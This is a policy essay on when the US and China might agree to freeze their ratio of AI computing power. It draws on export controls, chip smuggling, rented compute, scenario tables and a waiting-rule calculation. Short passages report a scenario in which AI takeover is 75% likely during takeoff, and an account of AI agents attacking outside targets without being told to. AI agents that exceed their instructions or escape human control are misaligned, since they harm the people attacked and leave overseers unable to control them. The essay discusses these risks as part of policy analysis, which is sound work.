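When Beijing discouraged purchases of weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, IFP suggested that it might have been protecting the market for Chinese chips or holding out for a better American chip, the B30A. In the first case, Chinese demand for the H200 would depend fairly little on what Washington offers, while in the second, Beijing would buy large numbers of chips once the offer improved. Parrack still put the ratio at 9 to 1 in October, which suggests that far fewer than a million H200s had arrived, though Parrack's counting method may differ.

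### Smuggling

Smuggled chips add to China's total but don't appear in Nvidia's accounts. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and newer chips use less for the same processing power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 was 660,000. Both estimates could be right if smuggling grew quickly in 2026.

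The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because Taiwan lists the first country a server goes to, while China lists the country where it was made. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The figures also include ordinary servers, which China can legally buy. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost between $350,000 and $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

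They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, China would have gained the equivalent of about half a million H100s, almost half of what its own companies are likely to make this year. The figure could be lower, because some of the money paid for ordinary servers. It could also be higher, because chips travel by other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

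Better enforcement can slow new deliveries within weeks, but it can't remove the chips already in China. According to Rhodium Group, on 23 November the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which bars selling them controlled American technology without a licence. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order.

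Prices suggest that supply was already tight before these steps. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that a rack of Nvidia B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market. Such a high price also rewards anyone who finds a new way around the controls, so the effect of a crackdown may fade.

### Rented compute

Rented compute affects the ratio only if the ratio counts chips by user rather than by owner. In that case, it can change the ratio fastest, because a customer can gain or lose access in a day.

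Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could not buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much of the region's planned capacity was meant for Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. About 15 deals of that size would provide half a million H100-equivalents.

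Washington closed most of this route within a few months. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. By early November, Nvidia was pressing its cloud partners to fill a 51% quota of non-Chinese customers. The BIS rule took effect on 19 November. It applies above a threshold equal to about 330 B200s, and Tencent's deal was about 45 times that size.

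Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, and also covers chips whose owner starts renting them to Chinese customers after the original export. BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

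The rule still leaves some gaps. Each unlinked data centre can serve Chinese customers up to the threshold, which is enough to run a finished model but far too little to train a leading one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so a Chinese company could move that work abroad and free its chips at home for AI models. The rule also applies only to overseas data centres, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

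Even so, the commercial effect was quick. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of SemiAnalysis's data. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them overseas.

The next table shows how much the three fast channels could change the ratio at the end of 2026. The first figure uses IFP's estimate of the most the H200 rule would permit. The second comes from the trade data, and the third is only an illustration.

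| China's foreign compute in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Ratio at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.3 to 1 |
| H200 sales | 1 million | 7.8 to 1 |
| New smuggling | 0.5 million | 8.9 to 1 |
| Rentals from American owners, counted by user | 0.5 million | 8.7 to 1 |
| All three | 2 million | 6.1 to 1 |

So American policy and enforcement could move the ratio between about 6 to 1 and 10 to 1 in a single year. China's share would be 14% at 6 to 1 and 9% at 10 to 1.

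### Foundries, memory and equipment

Controls on foreign foundries mainly prevent sudden falls in the ratio. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, so a Chinese designer with access to one can get modern chips in months without waiting for a Chinese factory. The 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC were enough for up to 1.45 million of its 910C chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026.

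Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. If the rule works, it will stop another million H100-equivalents from reaching China, so its effect won't appear as a change in the ratio.

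Memory controls act more slowly because chipmakers can stockpile memory. The HBM that Samsung sold to Chinese firms in the last month before the limits took effect was enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 665,000 H100-equivalents. Two years later, the controls are only starting to limit Chinese production severely. By contrast, BIS published its text on rented compute just three days before it took effect, which left little time for new purchases.

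Equipment controls take the longest to affect the ratio. Engineers may need a year or more to install a new machine and bring it into full production, and the machine then makes chips for many years. A sale in 2027 might therefore do little for China's share before 2029. Limits on spare parts and servicing could take effect sooner, because Chinese factories need them to keep foreign machines running. Equipment controls also affect memory, since CXMT needs advanced tools to expand its output of HBM.

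To change the ratio before signing a freeze in 2027, Washington would have to use chip sales, smuggling enforcement or rentals. Its decisions on chipmaking equipment would mainly affect what China could expect to gain by waiting until the 2030s.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's December 2026 study combines these channels in two policy scenarios. It models each scenario with weak and with strong growth in Chinese production, starting from a ratio of about 6 to 1.

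In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies can rent American compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. In both scenarios, the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rentals, so the first is looser than the second but tighter than the policy of early 2026.

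| Policy and Chinese production ramp | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | China's share in 2027 | China's share in 2030 | Average yearly change in China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access, weak ramp | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% | +10% |
| Managed access, strong ramp | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% | +26% |
| Strict enforcement, weak ramp | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 7.7% | 5.6% | −10% |
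| Strict enforcement, strong ramp | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 7.7% | 16.7% | +29% |

The last three columns are calculations from Rhodium Group's ratios. The yearly changes are relative, as in the waiting rule.

The ratio depends only on American policy in 2027, but by 2030 China's production ramp matters just as much. The ratio ends up at 5 to 1 under either managed access with a weak ramp or strict enforcement with a strong one. Strict enforcement lowers China's share in 2030 by 11 percentage points if the ramp is weak and by 8 if it is strong.

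Strict enforcement doubles the ratio in about a year mainly because Rhodium Group includes rented chips in China's total. If the American installed base doubled in that time, the ratio would double only if China's total didn't grow. China would almost certainly own more chips by then, so it would have to lose enough rented chips to offset the increase. The ratio would rise more slowly if chips were counted by owner.

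Because Rhodium Group counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by use, chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia could appear in both totals. Under managed access, Washington could withdraw part of the compute in China's share. Beijing would probably value a quarter of the total less if it rented much of that quarter from American companies than if it owned all of it.

Epoch AI's forecasts make rapid growth in chip output look doubtful and suggest that the ratio could exceed 17 to 1.

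Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either policy. Goujon and colleagues say China would most likely retaliate by using its hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. Retaliation could lower the ratio by slowing American construction, but it would have to be severe to matter much. Cutting the chips that the United States added in 2026 by a tenth would have lowered the baseline ratio only from 10.3:1 to 9.8:1.

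### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls only make China independent of American chips sooner. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei. Huawei then has more money to spend on factories and better designs, and more programmers learn to use its chips. If they are right, the controls lower China's share of AI computing power now but raise it later, and the United States also loses the influence it has as China's supplier.

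Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment soared after the first controls, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell steeply. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, describes Huawei as increasingly central to what China has left after the restrictions of November 2026. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* points out that controls on chips do not restrict expertise. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of what Chinese developers achieved without the restricted chips.

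But timing alone can't show that the controls caused Huawei's expansion. Beijing created its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls of October 2022. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, which weakens Huang's argument that American sales could keep China dependent. It seems to have decided to support Chinese chipmakers whether or not Nvidia can sell there.

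Huawei has been limited more by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory than by demand, and an extra order from Alibaba doesn't produce more of that memory. More orders could eventually persuade CXMT and its investors to build more capacity, but Beijing already has strong reasons to pay for that capacity itself.

The gap between the best US and Chinese chips has also widened under the controls. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This is good evidence that China has not yet caught up, but weaker evidence of what the controls on chip sales have done, because Huawei's latest chip fell back partly when the foundry controls cut off its access to TSMC's dies.

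The self-reliance argument applies differently to chips and to equipment. Selling China an H200 may take an order away from Huawei, while selling the country a lithography machine lets SMIC make more of Huawei's chips. Someone who worries most about Chinese self-reliance could therefore favour selling chips and still want tight limits on equipment.

Chinese chipmaking is not the only measure of the export controls' success. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls are mainly about advanced AI, with semiconductors as the means. If the next few years are decisive for AI, the United States might accept faster Chinese chipmaking in the 2030s in exchange for a larger lead now. On this view, selling chips to China has its own drawback, because it immediately strengthens Chinese AI companies. Goujon and colleagues note that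 leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named access to compute as a core limit on their ability to compete.

The controls have probably made Beijing and Chinese companies work harder to replace the chips they lost, but the extra effort has not yet made up for the loss. Whether it will in the 2030s is much less certain, and the trends since 2022 are weak evidence either way.

### Early losses and later gains

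The extra effort would have to be large to make up for lost sales by 2030. Suppose China could import 1 million H100-equivalents every year from 2027 to 2030, while its own production grew by 40% a year from 1.1 million in 2026. Without those imports, Chinese production would have to grow by about 56% a year for China to add as much compute by the end of 2030.

| End of year | New compute since 2026 with sales and 40% growth | New compute since 2026 without sales and 56% growth |
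|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 2028 | 5.7 million | 4.4 million |
| 2029 | 9.7 million | 8.6 million |
| 2030 | 14.9 million | 15.1 million |

If the lost sales raised China's growth only to 45% a year, China would not catch up until 2033. But after that, it would add more compute each year than it would have with the imports, and its share would keep rising faster.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Larger imports would raise the growth rate that China needs to break even. The example also leaves out equipment controls, which could stop production from accelerating however hard Chinese companies tried. Ending sales could also slow Chinese chipmakers in some respects, because having advanced chips to study and use might help them improve their own designs faster.

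ICLE describes the debate over controls as fundamentally about timelines, and the controls' effect on a freeze also depends on timing. Between now and about 2028, strict controls lower the share that China would lock in by signing. Considering share alone, that gives Washington a reason to wait a year or two before signing. After that, if the self-reliance argument is right, strict controls raise the share China could expect by waiting longer. If it is wrong, they keep China's share low in both periods, and Beijing gains little by holding out.

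Neither government can be sure which policy will last. If Beijing gave equal odds to Rhodium Group's two policies for 2027, it would expect an average share of about 10%, or a ratio of roughly 9 to 1. A plan that runs to 2030 also has to allow for a new Congress in January 2027 and a new president in January 2029, either of which could change the controls again.

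## Calculating when each side would rather freeze

The waiting rule compares the yearly growth of a state's share with the yearly risk of going without a freeze. Rhodium Group's four scenarios imply growth rates for 2027 to 2030, assuming that its ratios are year-end figures. The rates below use continuous compounding, as the rule does, so 23% here equals 26% compounded once a year.

| Ratio, 2027 to 2030 | China's share | China's growth per year | US share | US growth per year |
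|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 12.5% to 16.7% | +10% | 87.5% to 83.3% | −1.6% |
| 7 to 1, then 3 to 1 | 12.5% to 25.0% | +23% | 87.5% to 75.0% | −5.1% |
| 12 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 7.7% to 16.7% | +26% | 92.3% to 83.3% | −3.4% |
| 12 to 1, then 17 to 1 | 7.7% to 5.6% | −11% | 92.3% to 94.4% | +0.8% |

On the first three paths, the United States should sign by the end of 2027 even if waiting carries no risk, because its share falls from then on. China should hold out until 2030 unless the yearly risk is above 10%, 23% or 26%, depending on the path. On the last path, China should sign at once. The United States could gain by waiting only if the yearly risk is below 0.8%.

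That limit is low because the United States would already have nearly all of the two countries' computing power. Going from 12:1 to 17:1 cuts China's share by more than a quarter, but the same 2 percentage points raise the American share by little more than 2%, spread over three years. So a US government that cares about its share, and thinks a freeze would remove a risk of even 1% a year, should sign by the end of 2027 on all four paths.

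### Choosing a date from today's ratio

Rhodium Group's scenarios start from a US-to-China ratio of about 6 to 1 in 2026, which gives China 14.3% of the total. On all four paths, China's share falls during 2027 before any recovery. Each government can sign now, sign at the end of 2027 or wait until the end of 2030. No treaty could be ready this month, so "now" means a deal reached before the ratio has moved much. The next table shows which date gives each government its highest expected share.

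| Ratio in 2026, 2027 and 2030 | 1% yearly risk | 5% yearly risk | 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 5 | China 2030, US 2027 | Both now | Both now |
| 6, 7, 3 | China 2030, US 2027 | China 2030, US now | China 2030, US now |
| 6, 12, 5 | China 2030, US 2027 | China now, US 2027 | Both now |
| 6, 12, 17 | China now, US 2027 | China now, US 2027 | Both now |

Both sides prefer to sign now on three of the four paths at a 10% risk, and on all four above about 14%. The United States has a reason to wait until the end of 2027 to sign only if the risk is below about 2% under managed access or 7% under strict enforcement.

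Strict enforcement could also make China harder to persuade. On the path from 6 to 12 to 5, China would accept today's ratio at any yearly risk above 4%. Once enforcement has halved its share, it would hold out at any risk up to 26%, because a freeze would lock in a small share that it could otherwise expect to grow. The United States would then have a better ratio to preserve, but China would be less willing to agree to it unless it had lost confidence in its factories. China would have less reason to hold out if negotiators counted chips by owner, because its share would then fall less in 2027.

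### What each side values

The United States might care about the ratio itself. If AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, a lead in compute may compound, and a lead of 17 to 1 could be worth much more than one of 12 to 1. The ratio on that path grows by about 12% a year, so the United States would wait at any yearly risk below that. Under strict enforcement, the ratio would double in 2027, so the United States would wait out that year at almost any risk.

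The next table shows the highest yearly risk of catastrophe at which each side would still wait from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030. The last row assumes that a catastrophe would make a state's share worthless and also cause it a further loss equal to the value of the whole prize.

| What the state values | China, 7 to 5 | China, 7 to 3 | China, 12 to 5 | US, 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the total | 10% | 23% | 26% | 0.8% |
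| Its compute relative to its rival's | 11% | 28% | 29% | 12% |
| Its share, less the damage from a catastrophe | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

China's answer barely changes between the first two rows, because a small share is almost the same as the ratio. The American limit rises fifteenfold. A Chinese negotiator who knows exactly how the chip industry will develop could still misjudge Washington's preferred date by years if they guess wrong about what Washington values.

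In a plausible middle case, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. This follows from Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes an American lab's research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. Raising the compute ratio from 12:1 to 17:1 would then increase the American lead in research speed by about 6% a year. Washington would wait if it put the yearly risk at 3%, but not at 10%.

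The last row matters most for China. On the three paths where China gains share, a government that cared only about its share would tolerate a yearly risk of catastrophe of 10% to 26% before preferring a freeze. If it also counted the damage from a catastrophe, it would prefer a freeze at a yearly risk of 1% to 4%.

### What could end the wait

For China, the yearly risk includes the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead before Chinese factories catch up. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute in US policy is whether such a lead is possible. Some think AI that can build its own successors would put the leader permanently ahead, while others expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, in which case China would lose little by being late.

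Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. Spread evenly over the next two years, that is about 17% a year. If half of those cases gave the United States a decisive lead (an invented fraction, which nobody has measured), China's yearly risk from this source would be 8 or 9%. However, America's large lead in compute has not yet produced a large lead in models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

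Both sides also risk losing control of AI. The same post gives an illustrative example, not a forecast. In it, takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. That equals about 60% a year, far above any growth rate in the first table. If companies had to show that each step was safe, the total risk would fall to about 40%. With three leading companies, each would run a risk of roughly 1% a month, so the combined risk would still be around 30% a year.

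These risks would begin with takeoff, so the yearly risk is probably low until then and jumps when takeoff starts. Under the rule, a state whose share is growing should sign just before the jump. The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about when that will be. One milestone they forecast is an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than give it up. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly earlier medians for both.

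Those two years matter a lot to China. If the ratio changes steadily between Rhodium Group's dates, China's share in mid-2028 would be at or below its current 14.3% on every path. By mid-2030 it would be between 15% and 22% on the three paths where China gains. A Chinese government that agreed with Kokotajlo would therefore have no reason to wait, while one that agreed with Lifland might. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a US–China deal, puts superintelligence in 2030 without one. On that schedule, a freeze at the end of 2030 would probably come too late to matter.

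Waiting could raise the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose between racing and pausing, and finds that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when they are nearly even. If a smaller gap in chips also meant a smaller gap in AI, China would reach its best ratio at a more dangerous time. In some of the model's cases, the leader prefers to pause while the laggard still wants to race and close the gap. The calculation from shares gives the same pattern, but because the leader has less left to gain.

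The rule uses only the part of the risk that a freeze would remove. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the chance of a global catastrophe as 80% if both countries race and 27% if both stop capability research for a year while continuing to work on safety. The benefit depends on whether the danger ends once the first country has completed its takeoff. With a two-year pause, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7% if it does, but stays at 79% if the second country must still go through its own takeoff.

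Capability research would continue under a freeze on the compute ratio, so a freeze would remove much less risk than a pause. It might not protect China from a decisive American lead, since the United States could use its frozen advantage of 6 or 12 to 1 to automate research first. If a freeze cut a 10% yearly risk only to 8%, each side should decide as if the risk were 2%, and China would wait until 2030 on every path where it expects to gain. The "both now" results in the second table therefore depend on the freeze including real limits on dangerous development.

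### When the two sides expect different ratios

Each government can find a forecast that supports its preference. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race* (2026) cites a forecast of 118 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity and predicts that the United States will keep a substantial lead through 2030. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

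A Chinese official could cite Huawei's 1.4-nanometre target for 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei and SMIC about five years behind TSMC now. Epoch AI expects TSMC to reach 1.4 nanometres by 2029, so meeting the target would nominally shrink the gap to about two years, but Huawei's stacked chips would still use more power, have lower yields and cost more. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) suggests that American electricity shortages may be among the biggest deciding factors.

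Under strict enforcement, the ratio is 12 to 1 at the end of 2027. Both governments know the ratio but may disagree about whether it will be 17 to 1 or 5 to 1 by 2030. With a yearly risk of 5%, there are four combinations of their forecasts.

| US expects | China expects | US, if it values its share | US, if it values the ratio | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 | Signs | Waits | Waits |
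| 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| 17 to 1 | 17 to 1 | Signs | Waits | Signs |
| 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | Signs | Signs | Waits |

If each government believes the forecast that favours it, and Washington values the ratio, both wait. If each believes the forecast that is worse for it, both want to sign at once. When they believe the same forecast, one of them usually wants to wait, because a forecast that favours one side is worse for the other. If Washington values only its share, it wants to sign at once in every row, so the date depends only on what Beijing expects.

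The deadlock in the first row is hard to break by changing the ratio. At a 5% risk, an American government that values the ratio would rather wait until 2030 than accept anything below 14.6 to 1, while China would rather wait than accept anything above 6 to 1. No single ratio would satisfy both until the yearly risk reached about 19%. If the American government valued its share of total computing power instead, the two sides' optimistic forecasts of their own shares would add up to 111%, and any risk above 3.5% would leave room for a deal.

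A treaty is more likely if both sides are pessimistic about their own prospects, but that pessimism may not last once they start talking. China knows more about its own factories than the United States does. If China pressed for a freeze, American officials could reasonably conclude that Chinese chipmaking was going badly, raise their own forecast and decide to wait. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its eagerness, so the two governments might never discover that they both want to sign.

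### The inputs that matter most

When the United States would prefer to freeze depends more on what it values than on any forecast. China's preferred timing depends most on how quickly it ramps up production, since under strict enforcement its share grows by between −11% and +26% a year after 2027, depending on that ramp.

Holding out for the strong ramp can make sense for China even if the ramp is less likely than not. If the ratio is 12 to 1 at the end of 2027, and China expects either 5 to 1 or 17 to 1 by 2030, then at a yearly risk of 5% it should wait until 2030 if it sees at least a 30% chance of 5 to 1. At a yearly risk of 10%, it needs a 43% chance. If the chance of 5 to 1 is below 19%, China should sign even if waiting carries no risk. Epoch AI's forecasts make 5 to 1 by 2030 look unlikely without foreign chips, so a Chinese government that accepted those forecasts and looked no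 further than 2030 should probably sign early.

China has more reason to wait if it looks beyond 2030. AI Futures Project judged in an earlier analysis that China would not have a fully domestic chip supply chain before 2030, and that strong enforcement could delay one until between 2035 and 2040. It also thought China would be in a strong position if the decisive period for AI came in the 2030s. Starting from 12 to 1 at the end of 2027, with a yearly risk of 10%, China would do better to wait until the end of 2035 if the ratio had fallen below about 4.8 to 1 by then. That is a much easier target than 5 to 1 by 2030. China's willingness to wait therefore depends heavily on whether it expects the next few years to settle the outcome.

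US export policy could change the forecast faster than Chinese chip production could. In IFP's most aggressive export scenario for 2026, in which Nvidia sells the B30A to China and every other American chip company sells comparable chips there, China would have gained 1.1 times as much compute as the United States.

The present ratio has little effect on the preferred date for a freeze, at least for China. If analysts have miscounted by the same factor every year, so that 7 to 1 falling to 5 to 1 is really 10.5 to 1 falling to 7.5 to 1, China's share still grows by about 10% a year. Negotiators need an accurate count to write the ratio into a treaty, but the trend matters more for choosing when to sign.

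### How a wrong forecast would show itself

If the ratio changes steadily from 12 to 1 at the end of 2027, the two strict-enforcement paths should be distinguishable a year later, when it would be about 13.5 to 1 on one path and 9 to 1 on the other. But China's gains may come late, and then the two paths would look alike through 2028 and diverge only in 2029 or 2030. Governments would therefore have to watch the factors that determine the ratio as well as the ratio itself.

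Memory should give the earliest warning that China's ramp is stronger than forecast. The sign would be Huawei shipping many more Ascend 950s with Chinese-made HBM in early 2027 than the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects for all of 2026. Chip stacking won't affect the ratio before 2030, but Huawei's phone chips can give an earlier sign. The company's roadmap has their transistor density rising by about 5% a year until 2030, then jumping by more than a third in 2031. A phone chip well ahead of that schedule would suggest that Epoch AI's forecast is too low. Orders for bonding machines might also suggest this, although Epoch AI considers them a noisy signal. Besi's unit orders for these machines more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, but not all of them came from China.

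Satellite images can show whether Chinese chips are reaching large data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the size and number of its cooling units. It put the site's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the compute at the largest American site, Colossus 2. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so an estimate for one site is too uncertain to distinguish a ratio of 12 to 1 from 9 to 1. The paper also used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside, so if those estimates are wrong, the satellite figure could be wrong in the same direction.

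Nanos and colleagues look for smuggling by comparing the number of processors leaving the countries that make them with the number that data centres outside China report installing. If the gap between the two numbers widened despite the new controls, China would have more computing power than official figures suggest, and a forecast that assumed strict enforcement would be too favourable to the United States.

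The Carnegie Endowment warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are increasingly constraining American computing clusters, even though the largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on them this year. Delays would make chip sales a poor guide to the ratio, because Nvidia could ship chips that American companies lacked the electricity to run. The ratio based on chips sold would still move towards 17 to 1 while the ratio based on chips in use moved towards 5 to 1, so the two governments could each cite accurate figures for opposite forecasts.

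## Comparing the calculation with what each side says and does

If a freeze removed a yearly risk of 5%, Beijing would do best to sign immediately on three of Rhodium Group's four paths, and Washington would do best to sign either now or at the end of 2027. But Beijing has not publicly asked for a freeze, and Washington is keeping chips out of the talks while it tightens its controls. The two governments may expect a different ratio, see less danger, value something other than their share, or have reasons for holding back that are unrelated to timing.

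### Americans who want a longer lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two ways the next two years could go. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, and American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the gaps stay open, and Chinese developers remain only a few months behind by smuggling and renting chips and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports safety talks with China but thinks they will go best when the American lead is large.

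Its forecast for chips favours the United States. It forecasts that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same figures as in McGuire's aggressive case. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. It still argues that the time to act is running out, because AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, and a lead in compute would then compound.

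Whether this forecast justifies waiting depends on what Washington values. The next table assumes that the compute ratio rises from 8:1 to 11:1 over two years. It also assumes that the lead in AI models grows from eight months, the figure in McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, to Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months.

| What Washington values | Now | In two years | Growth per year |
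|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of compute | 88.9% | 91.7% | 1.5% |
| The compute ratio | 8 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 16% |
| Its lead in AI models | 8 months | 12 to 24 months | 20% to 55% |

Under the waiting rule, each growth rate is also the highest yearly risk at which waiting makes sense. A government that cared about its share would wait only if the yearly risk were very low, while one that valued its lead in proportion to the lead's length would wait at almost any risk. The last row overstates the case for waiting, though, because the lead in models could keep growing under a freeze at 8 to 1. Washington could therefore get some of that growth without delaying a freeze.

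Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger much more seriously than a plan to wait would suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower development, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Yet he also wanted tighter controls on China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying these controls would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

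These two aims fit together if the United States uses its lead to take more time. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, American developers can take at most as much extra time as they are ahead before China catches up, so an eight-month lead gives them at most eight months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, and Anthropic wants to secure a lead of almost exactly that length. Rhodium Group describes the same reasoning among supporters of tighter controls, who think the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too.

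In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. So he wanted the talks, the controls and the slowdown to proceed together, rather than putting off talks until the lead was secure. But he expected much of the effect to come from the slowdown at home.

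Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because its models compete with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and weaker Chinese developers would be easier to beat. It is also preparing for a possible stock market listing. But some of its choices cost it money. According to Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for the company, Anthropic stopped serving firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in restricted countries such as China. It probably lost few customers that way compared with what it might lose from slower development.

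### Pressure before a deal

McGuire reaches a similar policy from a different starting point. He led work on US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. Writing before the Beijing summit in May, he argued that China won't accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating. He wanted Washington to limit any dialogue to safety while tightening the controls as far as possible. That could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, after which Beijing might consider even modest limits on American AI worth having.

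McGuire considers two other ways to change Beijing's mind and rejects both. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it then keeps its promises. It could also wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a test ban and set up a hotline within nine months of that crisis, and McGuire thinks China's leaders lack a comparable memory.

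Much of this reasoning matches the waiting rule but leaves out the arithmetic, which suggests that some kinds of pressure would work much better than others. Cutting off rented chips lowers China's share now but not the share it expects from its own factories later, which gives Beijing a stronger reason to wait. To weaken that reason, pressure has to convince Beijing that its factories will produce less than it expects. Controls on chipmaking equipment and servicing, which McGuire also wants to tighten, are better suited to that.

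McGuire's plan also lacks a stopping point. If a lead of 18 months is better than eight, 24 is better than 18, and a government that has just gained ten months will find it easy to seek six more. He says China would have little leverage in the eventual talks. That might make Beijing more willing to sign, but it would also give Washington less reason to offer Beijing anything.

He has no obvious commercial stake, but he helped run the policy he is defending, so his estimate of how much further the controls could extend the lead is also a judgment on his own work.

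### Keeping China dependent on American chips

The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) calls Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the American who argued hardest for selling AI chips to China. His forecast is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he told House committees on 1 December that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. He compared the danger to America's loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks.

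According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies see self-improving AI as another step in normal development, so they don't expect a brief period in which a lead in compute is decisive. If they are right, selling American chips to China now would do the United States little harm, and China's reliance on them could give Washington influence for years. A treaty on the ratio would also be less urgent, because Washington could change the ratio at any time by granting or refusing licences.

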